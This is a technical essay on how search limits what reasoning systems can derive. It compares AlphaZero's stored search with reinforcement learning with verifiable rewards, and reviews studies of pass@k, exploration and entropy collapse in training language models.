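Whether a system can reach a result inside its deductive closure depends in practice on how much search the derivation takes. Suppose a derivation has six steps, only one continuation is right at each step, and a model samples it with probability 0.1. If a checker looks only at the finished derivation, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1⁶, so the model needs about a million whole attempts on average. If the checker can confirm each step before the model goes on, each step takes about ten tries on average, and the whole derivation takes about 60 single-step tries.

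If a search needs n correct steps and each try at a step succeeds with probability p, it takes an average of 1/pⁿ tries at the whole sequence when only the final result can be checked, but only n/p tries at single steps when each step can be checked. Even one check halfway greatly reduces the search, which is one reason mathematicians prove lemmas.

| Where the checks come | Tries if p = 0.1 | Tries if p = 0.5 |
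|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1,000,000 whole derivations | 64 whole derivations |
| After steps 3 and 6 | 2,000 half-derivations | 16 half-derivations |
| After every step | 60 single steps | 12 single steps |

As the right-hand column shows, training that raises the probability of a correct step from 0.1 to 0.5 can make the search with a single final check more than 15,000 times shorter. But RLVR learns only from groups of attempts that contain a success, and with eight attempts per problem and p at 0.1, only about eight groups in a million do. The pass@k studies try to measure how often trained models overcome this limit in practice.

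Checking each step is also harder than the example suggests. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but most valid steps lead nowhere. To reduce the search to 60, the checker would also have to detect progress, which a proof checker can't do.

In 1986, Dietterich proposed a theory of this kind of improvement, which he called test incorporation. He started from a naive problem solver that generates candidates and tests each one, and proposed that every speed-up consists of moving part of the test into the generator. To sort ten numbers, a naive program would test up to 3,628,800 orderings. The test requires, among other things, that the first number be the smallest. If the generator picks the smallest number first, then the smallest of the remaining nine, and so on, it needs only 45 comparisons. RLVR does something similar with probabilities, since the results of the check gradually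 change what the model is likely to generate.

### AlphaZero's stored search

AlphaZero's training loop does this for chess and also supplies the missing way to judge progress. Its network reads a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability p for each legal move, and a value v, which estimates the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

1. From the current position, the program explores lines of play. At each position along a line, it follows the move with the highest score Q + c·p·√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. Moves with a high p get tried early, and moves that turn out well get tried often.
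2. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses this v to update the averages for all the moves that led there.
3. After hundreds of lines, the program works out each move's share of the tries, π, and uses these shares to choose a move.
4. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum runs over the legal moves.

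If the network gives a knight move a probability of 10% and the search then uses 60% of its tries on it, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards 60%, and does the same in similar positions. The next search starts roughly where the last one finished and can look further ahead. Searching six moves deep means examining 729 million lines if the search considers 30 moves at every turn, but only 729 if the network has narrowed the choice to three.

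A Soar chunk also stores the result of a search, but it applies that result only where its conditions match exactly, and it is as reliable as the theory behind it. AlphaZero's policy extends to new positions and can be wrong about them. These errors are tolerable because each new search corrects the policy's mistakes, and because the rules, not the network, determine the final result of a game.

AlphaZero is as much a problem for standard information theory as the grandmaster was for Dietterich. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short to write down. One classical measure of the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program (with a record of its random choices) can output AlphaZero's trained weights by running the whole training process,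 so by this measure the large network contains hardly more information than the short program.

Finzi and colleagues trace the oddity to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power. Their measure, epiplexity, is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with a fixed amount of computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create information, because it lets a limited observer extract structure that it couldn't extract before. This seems the right way to think about deductive closure, though epiplexity doesn't measure whether the extracted structure will be useful for any particular task.

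### How far search had gone by the end of 2026

The strongest evidence that deductive closures are worth searching comes from mathematics. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the entire space. This is the invariant subspace problem. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a solution by its language model Claude, which constructed an operator with no such subspace.

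Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof in Lean and ran it through three separate checkers. It traced all 55,855 pieces of Lean code that the proof depends on and found that they rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The counterexample had therefore always been in the deductive closure of those axioms. Yet two preprints from 2023 had claimed to prove the opposite, so people can accept a set of axioms and still be far from knowing what follows from them.

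Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the written proof is five pages long. With a proof that short, the difficulty must have lain mostly in the number of other things one could try.

In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives, so an efficient algorithm for finding one is unlikely to exist. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, described the central construction as a completely new and bizarre code, unlike the ones specialists had been using, in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The model evidently reached an unfamiliar idea while staying within a deductive closure.

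The matrix multiplication result shows that search can also prove that something does not exist. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ operations, and decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. OpenAI's October release included a method with exponent 9/4, and in November OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound far more shocking than the method, because he had expected proving any bound above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A search through proofs could establish the bound because the proof is finite, whereas a search through algorithms could not, because there are infinitely many of them.

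The few published figures for the amount of search required are strikingly low. In August 2026 Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude raised the share of zeros known to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic reports that this took two sessions and 31 million output tokens. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, so 31 million tokens of blind guessing would not have found the improvement. Almost all of the reduction in search must come from what the model had learned about which steps are promising.

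These figures come only from successes, however. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten long-standing problems that its model solved that summer, but *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown saying that the model had failed on other major problems and that it could be run with much more computation.

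The failures did not set a lasting limit. None of the ten problems was a Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. By late November, Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, after about six weeks of work. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

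It is harder to say how much of this ability came from self-improvement loops, since the models were also trained on a great deal of human mathematics. But the proofs undercut the idea that deductive closure stops a system from improving in mathematics. The limit there is the amount of search required, which learned policies reduce.

### Facts that no derivation supplies

Deductive closure does limit a program when a question is about the world. No amount of computing would have added to the database the fact that Homer was a man. Dietterich's rewritten chapter gives a short proof that this holds generally. If a program receives no input, what it can do with unlimited computation is the same whenever it is measured, because a later run can only repeat or continue the same computation.

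Dietterich had taken a different view in 1986, when he counted AM as gaining knowledge without input. He also imagined a program that generates random sentences and accepts each one that doesn't contradict those it already holds. Such a program would leave its deductive closure, but it would also accept many falsehoods, because consistency is its only test. The later chapter treats a genuine source of randomness as an input, so under its definition this program does have input. Leaving the closure is easy, but a program needs evidence to be right about the world afterwards.

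Whether a modern loop gains knowledge in Dietterich's sense depends on where its rewards come from. A proof checker's verdict follows from the axioms, so a model and its checker together gain no such knowledge. The same is true of a model and a simulator, as in Lenat's Newtonian example. This doesn't matter in chess, where the rules fully define the game, but it does in a simulated drug trial, where the equations may not describe the patient correctly.

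If the answer key contains a laboratory measurement, or the test runs on a real machine, the reward does bring in outside information, but slowly. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit per attempt. If a model must guess a compound's melting point from 1,000 equally likely temperatures, and the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", it will need about 500 guesses on average. A thermometer would give the answer in one reading, if the loop has access to a thermometer or to someone who will take the reading.

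Base models start with a large stock of observed facts from pretraining. A loop that receives no new information can keep deriving consequences from those facts for a long time, including some that nobody expected. It still can't determine the melting point of a compound that nobody has made, unless that follows from facts already on record.

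## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model could not

PRODIGY's learned rules made it faster at problems it could already solve. Many researchers think RLVR does much the same to a language model, raising the probability of correct answers the base model could already produce and adding no new ones. Taken literally, the claim that RLVR adds no new answers can't be false, because a base model already gives every possible answer some probability. It can be tested only with a limit on the number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a problem as solvable by a model if at least one of a fixed number of sampled answers passes the check.

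### Measuring reach with pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Drawing exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

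where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. For example, if one of 256 attempts is correct, half of all selections of 128 attempts include it, so the estimate of pass@128 is 0.5. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

When k is large, pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve at all, rather than how reliably it solves them. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem one time in ten. A scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@256, while B rises from 10% to almost 100%. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, the trained model's lead over the base model should vanish as k grows.

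### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which made this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Most of their models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and they drew up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

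The range of problems a model could solve also shrank as training went on. In one run of 450 steps, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

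Pass@k can also register new abilities. A model trained by distillation, which here meant imitating solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed above its base model at every k, so the measure does not simply favour base models. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was quite likely to produce the RLVR-trained model's solutions itself, though they checked only two problems. They concluded that the base model sets a bound on what current RLVR can achieve.

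### Longer training

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Their method, ProRL, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and uses several measures to keep its answers varied. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that this expands the range of problems the model can solve and that it continues to outperform the base model.

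Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, checked this problem by problem, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics. An earlier version kept its lead over the starting model on a few kinds of puzzle, such as colouring a graph with 20 points, up to the largest number of attempts shown. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, that version scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to its 40% with 1,024. Long training can therefore enable a model to solve some new problems while reducing the total number it can solve.

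In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculated how much noise counts like these contain. If a model solves a problem in none of 256 attempts before training and in one of 256 afterwards, that single success had an even chance of falling in the second batch even if training changed nothing. The second batch needs at least five successes, with none in the first, before the probability of such a coincidence drops below 5%.

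After an ordinary RLVR run, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 38 of the 265 problems it had not solved before, but it solved only three of them five or more times. It also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems it had solved before, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for gains.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame the losses on training that continues after it has stopped being useful. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1, so more practice on it only concentrates probability on fewer solutions, without enabling the model to solve new problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose by 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by 4.6.

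### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right one time in a thousand, so 1,024 blind guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. Some of the base models' success at large k could be due to lucky guesses.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, gave credit only when both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution's reasoning several times. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts per problem up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, and the difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks.

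They also prove that, on average, RLVR favours correct reasoning. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, and so earns an above-average reward. But it applies only when a group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones, so it can explain why sound reasoning becomes more common in a model, but not how a model solves a problem for the first time.

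Guessing can't fully explain why the base models overtook the trained ones. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six AIME problems. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where passing a full test suite by luck is nearly impossible.

Judging the reasoning is difficult, though. One solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is right and the errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct. Whether this solution passes depends on how strict the judge is.

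RLVR also does not always make the written reasoning more useful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much its answer depended on the missing part. After RLVR on 40 puzzle tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of them, even though accuracy generally improved. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which examines the network's internals, concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the probabilities of outputs, not by reshaping the network's representations of arithmetic reasoning errors. For this narrow case, that supports the view that RLVR re-weights what is already in the base model.

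### Why a problem that always fails teaches nothing

RLVR weights each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If every answer in a group is wrong, each reward equals the average, so the group's rewards don't change the model. GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, calculates an answer's advantage by dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, plus a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. If m of a group's G answers are correct, and m is neither 0 nor G, the average reward is m/G and the standard deviation is √(m(G − m))/G. A correct answer then gets an advantage of about √((G − m)/m) and a wrong one about −√(m/(G − m)). With one correct answer out of eight, these are +2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect on the update.

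If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ, which is close to Gp when p is small. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts is mixed in this way and contributes to training. The model therefore gets the least training from the problems that could most expand what it can solve.

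This result applies to one problem at a time. Practice on other problems changes the same weights and can make a hopeless problem solvable, which is presumably how ordinary RLVR comes to solve the few new problems it does. The result also depends on subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and made sure that a group of eight failures still changed the weights. Training then makes all eight answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried.

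Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. A refined version, which gives most weight to such problems, raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 16 to 19 out of 30. On three other benchmarks it matched or slightly exceeded the base model. The training needed no teacher, but the base model could already solve some of the training problems if given more attempts. A problem with a 99% chance of being solved within 256 attempts still produces eight failures in a row 87% of the time.

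### A few dozen solutions from a teacher

Another remedy is to show the model how to solve some of the problems it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They ran three rounds, each with three stages:

- The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
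- A teacher model writes detailed solutions to a few problems that the student solves only after more than 32 attempts, and to a few that it doesn't solve at all. The student learns to imitate them. The plan called for 20 problems per round, but the actual number ranged from 20 to 43.
- The model then trains with ordinary GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty, which keeps enough solvable ones to produce mixed groups.

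They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Individual results for ordinary RLVR ranged from a loss of 18.2 points for the Llama model on MATH500 to a gain of 24.4 for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, where it did slightly better than the curriculum.

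Across the five models, 538 problems were unsolved at first and 350 afterwards. Since 226 of the original 538 became solvable, the models must have lost the ability to solve 38 others. They therefore gained more problems than they lost, the reverse of what the studies of training without a teacher found.

| Training | Attempts per problem | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (Wu and colleagues) | 1,024 to 16,384 | 48 | 175 |
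| Ordinary RLVR, one 7-billion model (Chen, Zheng and colleagues) | 256 | 38 | 152 |
| Curriculum with a teacher, five models (Cai and colleagues) | 256 | 226 | 38 |

The numbers in the last row may be unreliable. For one Qwen model, the published pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems.

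Cai and colleagues do not state a limit on answer length, and unfinished or badly formatted answers could explain many of the failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that base models scored higher on every benchmark once the checker accepted a correct answer in any marked box. Part of the 9.8 points may therefore come from models learning to present answers they could already work out.

Even so, a gain this large probably means the model learned to solve some problems that the base model could not. The teacher wrote only 60 to 103 solutions per model, and the benefit carried over to other problems. But the model did not find the missing steps by itself, so the limit is now the supply of solutions from outside the loop. The experiment also can't show how much the teacher mattered, because concentrating on unsolved problems had helped without a teacher, and the experiment did not test the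 same choice of problems without one.

Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effects of worked examples and reinforcement learning, though they measure pass@1 and not reach. They trained a model to write programs in Q, a rare language used in finance. With worked examples in the prompt but no reinforcement learning, the model solved 0.4% of the test problems. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 5.0%. When training began with examples in half of the prompts and gradually withdrew them, the model reached 26.3% without any examples in the test. Outside help can thus raise scores much more when it gives reinforcement learning something to reward. The reward here also included partial credit for each test that a program passed, so the model could learn even from a group with no fully correct program.

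### What 256 failures rule out

If a model fails a problem 256 times, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Problems counted as unsolved can therefore include some that the model would solve if given more attempts. For some of the gains in the table, training probably just made these rare successes more common.

On long problems, however, the difference between sharpening and discovery is much less meaningful. In the earlier six-step derivation, with a check only at the end, a base model that gets each step right with probability 0.1 has a 0.03% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the chance becomes 98%. Each correct step was already fairly likely in the base model, but the model could not in practice find the whole solution. Competition problems with short solutions are a poor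 test of this effect, because the base model needs only a few hundred attempts to match the trained model.

The size of the models is another reason for caution, since the largest in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters and most have 8 billion or fewer. A larger base model may already solve nearly everything on such benchmarks, which would leave reinforcement learning little to add. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two 14-billion-parameter models gained only 8 and 16 problems and lost only 23 each.

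On harder problems, a larger model would also succeed more often at first, and so produce more of the groups with both correct and incorrect attempts that RLVR learns from. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that the strongest models can find solutions that people had failed to find for decades. Testing whether reinforcement learning made this possible would require giving the same models, before that training, the same number of attempts.

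## Why exploration runs dry

Reinforcement learning often leaves a model able to solve fewer problems than before, because the model stops producing some answers it used to try. AM also stopped finding good ideas long before it had tried everything it could express.

### AM's few levels

In *Evaluating AM* (1980), Lenat measured AM's progress in levels. A program reaches a new level when it defines a valuable group of connected concepts in terms of simpler ones. AM climbed from sets to numbers and arithmetic, and from there to primes, divisibility and unique factorization. When Lenat gave it some basic geometry, it climbed one level, to ideas such as parallel lines and similar triangles. These were nearly all of its major advances.

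Lenat counted about 200 new concepts from AM in this account, though he reported 300 elsewhere. He thought about 130 of the 200 were worth exploring, including about two dozen that were significant. He called the remaining 60 or 70 "real losers", such as the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2. Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. One was the class of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which Ramanujan had studied in 1915. The other was a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry, approximating any angle up to 180° to within one degree by adding two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees.

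Lenat later said that the share of bad concepts grew as AM moved into number theory, where it had no specialized heuristics, though these totals don't show when the bad concepts appeared. AM also fell into loops. After rating the composition of operations as interesting, it composed "Compose" with itself, then did the same with the result, producing an operation that needs five other operations as inputs. It also kept intersecting concepts with the empty set and getting the empty set. Lenat added a rule that treated any very regular pattern of activity as a sign of trouble. This rule worked against another of his, which gave extra priority to whatever topic AM had just been working on.

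AM seems to have been better at ranking ideas than at producing them. The concepts Lenat classed as losers ended up with much lower worth ratings than the winners in all but two cases, and AM spent about half as many tasks on each loser as on each winner. This is weak evidence because it depends on Lenat's own classification. AM was usually short of memory by the end of a run, but Lenat blamed its halt more on missing heuristics than on lack of memory.

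For Eurisko, Lenat therefore added two steps to AM's cycle. The program occasionally turns experience into new heuristics and, more rarely, changes the representation.

### Why a growing space defeats fixed heuristics

Haase's counting argument helps explain why AM needed those extra steps. One pass over a fixed vocabulary gives only a polynomial number of definitions, at most 13,225 for AM's 115 concepts taken in pairs. If the program can use the results as inputs, the second pass starts with 13,340 concepts and can form about 178 million pairs, and the third can form about 3 × 10¹⁶. This growth is faster than the exponential growth Haase described.

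AM's 200 or 300 concepts were a tiny part of this space, so AM did not stop for lack of combinations. Suppose that each cycle offers ten times as many worthwhile concepts as the one before, but a hundred times as many concepts overall. The share of worthwhile concepts then falls by a factor of ten per cycle, and a program that prunes no better than before will find fewer and fewer of them.

Haase built one pruning rule into Cyrano but had not shown that it was enough. Before the program adopted a new way of dividing objects into classes, it tested the division on a random sample and rejected it if the classes overlapped heavily, because a concept that covers nearly everything does little to distinguish one object from another.

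A language model prunes its search by sampling mostly high-probability continuations. Each reward adjusts these probabilities, which gives the model an advantage over AM, whose heuristics never changed. But these adjustments can also make the model stop exploring.

### How rewarded answers crowd out the others

Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At one point in a text, it is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens. Training software usually reports the average over many points. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17. Researchers call a rapid fall in entropy towards zero "entropy collapse".

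Suppose a problem has two sound methods. The model uses method A 60% of the time, method B 20% of the time, and a wrong approach the remaining 20%.

1. The model samples eight answers. On average about five use A, and one or two use B.
2. The checker gives every correct answer the same reward, whichever method it uses.
3. Training makes each correct answer more likely. A appears three times as often as B, so in the simplest form of the update it gets three times the push, and its lead grows.
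4. Later groups contain more of A and less of B. By the time B's probability has fallen to 5%, two-thirds of the groups contain no example of it, and these groups can't reinforce it.
5. Eventually almost every answer is correct. Groups in which all the rewards are equal become common, so the training signal fades, and the model is left with one method.

An approximate formula describes the change in entropy at each point in the text. A language model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. If a small update changes the score of token v by Δz(v), then

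ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p(v), Δz(v)).

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when training mostly makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens less likely. Entropy rises when an unlikely token turns out well or a likely one turns out badly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

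Entropy falls even though the usual algorithm, GRPO, balances positive and negative advantages within each group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, explain that models are consistently more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and that confidence magnifies an answer's effect on entropy. The correct answers therefore have the larger effect, which is to lower entropy.

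Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, once a model does better than uniform guessing, its maximum entropy falls as its expected reward rises. For example, if a problem has 1,000 possible solutions and 10 are correct, a uniform guesser has an entropy of log 1,000, or 6.9. A model that is always correct can have at most log 10, or 2.3. Going below 2.3 would mean favouring some correct solutions over others, which the reward does not require.

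### A formula for the ceiling

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple relation between entropy H and a model's score R on test problems:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and dataset. As entropy falls, the score rises. When H reaches zero, the model has no entropy left to trade for reward, and its score can't exceed b − a. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, for example, the ceiling is 50%.

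Cui and colleagues tested eleven base models from four families with three reinforcement-learning algorithms and no entropy control. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy (H) fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The two percentages are close because exp(H) is nearly a straight line when H is small. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. The curve's constants did not depend on the algorithm and changed smoothly with model size, so researchers could use small models to forecast the ceiling of larger ones.

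*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a relation of the same form, but only as an approximation. The derivation assumes that the ideal trained model earns full reward and that the learning rate shrinks on a particular schedule.

The ceiling depends on the training method. Cui and colleagues raised it with two methods that act on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, reports that once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times higher. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion one.

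In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers by coin flip. Because these rewards were unrelated to how likely an answer was, the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy, but entropy fell. They traced the fall to clipping, which the formula leaves out. Clipping is a standard cap on how much one update can change a token's probability. They also found that lower entropy did not by itself improve performance.

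The most direct test of how entropy relates to performance is *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, November 2026), which trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms on the same 8,000 problems. The algorithms' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 36% to 71%. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one trained with Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average score.

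The covariance formula did much better, correctly predicting whether entropy would rise or fall between saved versions of a model in 42 of 44 cases, with a typical error of 13% in the size of the change. The account of how entropy falls has therefore held up in ordinary training, but entropy alone is a poor guide to how good a model is or how much it can still improve. Yu, Li and Wu ran each algorithm only once and used a single model family, so their rankings are less certain than their finding that entropy is a poor guide.

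Average entropy doesn't show what kind of variety a model has lost. Yu, Li and Wu grouped correct solutions by strategy and computed the effective number of strategies, exp(−Σ q log q), where q is each strategy's share. Two equally common strategies count as 2, but a 90% to 10% split counts as only 1.4. Every trained model they could measure had a lower effective number than its base model, retaining between 84% and almost 100% of it. Models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts. GTPO kept the fewest. Its 7-billion-parameter model became much more reliable on a single attempt, but it solved only 89.6% of MATH500 within 64 attempts, compared with 94.8% for the base model.

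### Restoring variety

The traditional remedy for collapse is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that adjusts the bonus to keep entropy above a threshold, such as 0.2. Cui and colleagues found ordinary entropy bonuses ineffective, and a bonus encourages random mistakes as well as useful alternatives.

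Entrocraft, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues, controls entropy by choosing which answers the model learns from. When entropy drops below the target, it discards answers with above-average rewards, so the model learns only what to avoid. When entropy is too high, it discards the below-average ones. Of the entropy schedules compared using this method, a slow, steady decline worked best. The model kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off, and its pass@32 on the AIME 2025 competition was 50% higher than the baseline's. Improvement still stopped eventually, so entropy control reduces this limit but does not remove it.

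Variety can also come from a stronger model. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prepared a 1.5-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning by training it on 50,000 of a stronger model's correct solutions, chosen because the smaller model gave them low probability. They also lowered the probability of 50,000 wrong answers that the smaller model had rated as likely. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 29.0% on six benchmarks with one attempt, compared with 22.7% for a model that had started from an ordinary selection of the teacher's solutions. With 64 or 128 attempts, the two models averaged 68.8% and 62.9%, respectively. The advantage lasted through training, but it depended on a teacher that could already solve the problems.

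### Problems that are too easy

A model can also stop learning because its training problems have become too easy. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model already solved 82.5% of the test problems at the first attempt, so many groups of answers contained no failures. With ordinary GRPO, its score on the harder AIME 2025 rose only from 21.5% to 26.6%.

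The remedy changes how the model samples half of each group. For that half, the model picks every token at random, with equal probability, from the few most likely tokens above a minimum probability. With the same training problems, the score on AIME 2025 reached 41.7%, and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 57.9% under GRPO to 71.9%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the two halves provide a signal even when every answer is correct, but this can't be right if the reward depends only on correctness, because all the advantages would be zero. The method must work by making the model occasionally fail on easy problems and occasionally succeed on hard ones. Still, the result shows that a model can stop learning from a set of problems before it has learned everything it could from them.

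### Surges of entropy in agents

Agents can have the opposite problem. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents to do household tasks in a text-based world and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first, as the agents learned the correct format for their actions. Then it surged, subsided and surged again, often several times in one run.

The proposed explanation is that the network represents an agent's successful and failed attempts very similarly, since both consist largely of the same kinds of action in the same format. When training makes a failed attempt less likely, it also makes similar successful ones less likely. Probability spreads to other outputs, including repeated sentences and invented product details. The attempts then become more varied and interfere with each other less, so training can reinforce the successful ones again. As the agent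 settles on those, its attempts become alike, and the next surge begins.

Adding a term to the training objective that pushes apart the network's representations of successes and failures made training more stable. The term raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by about three percentage points on each task. With the term, a Llama model whose training had collapsed to a 0% success rate reached 79.7%.

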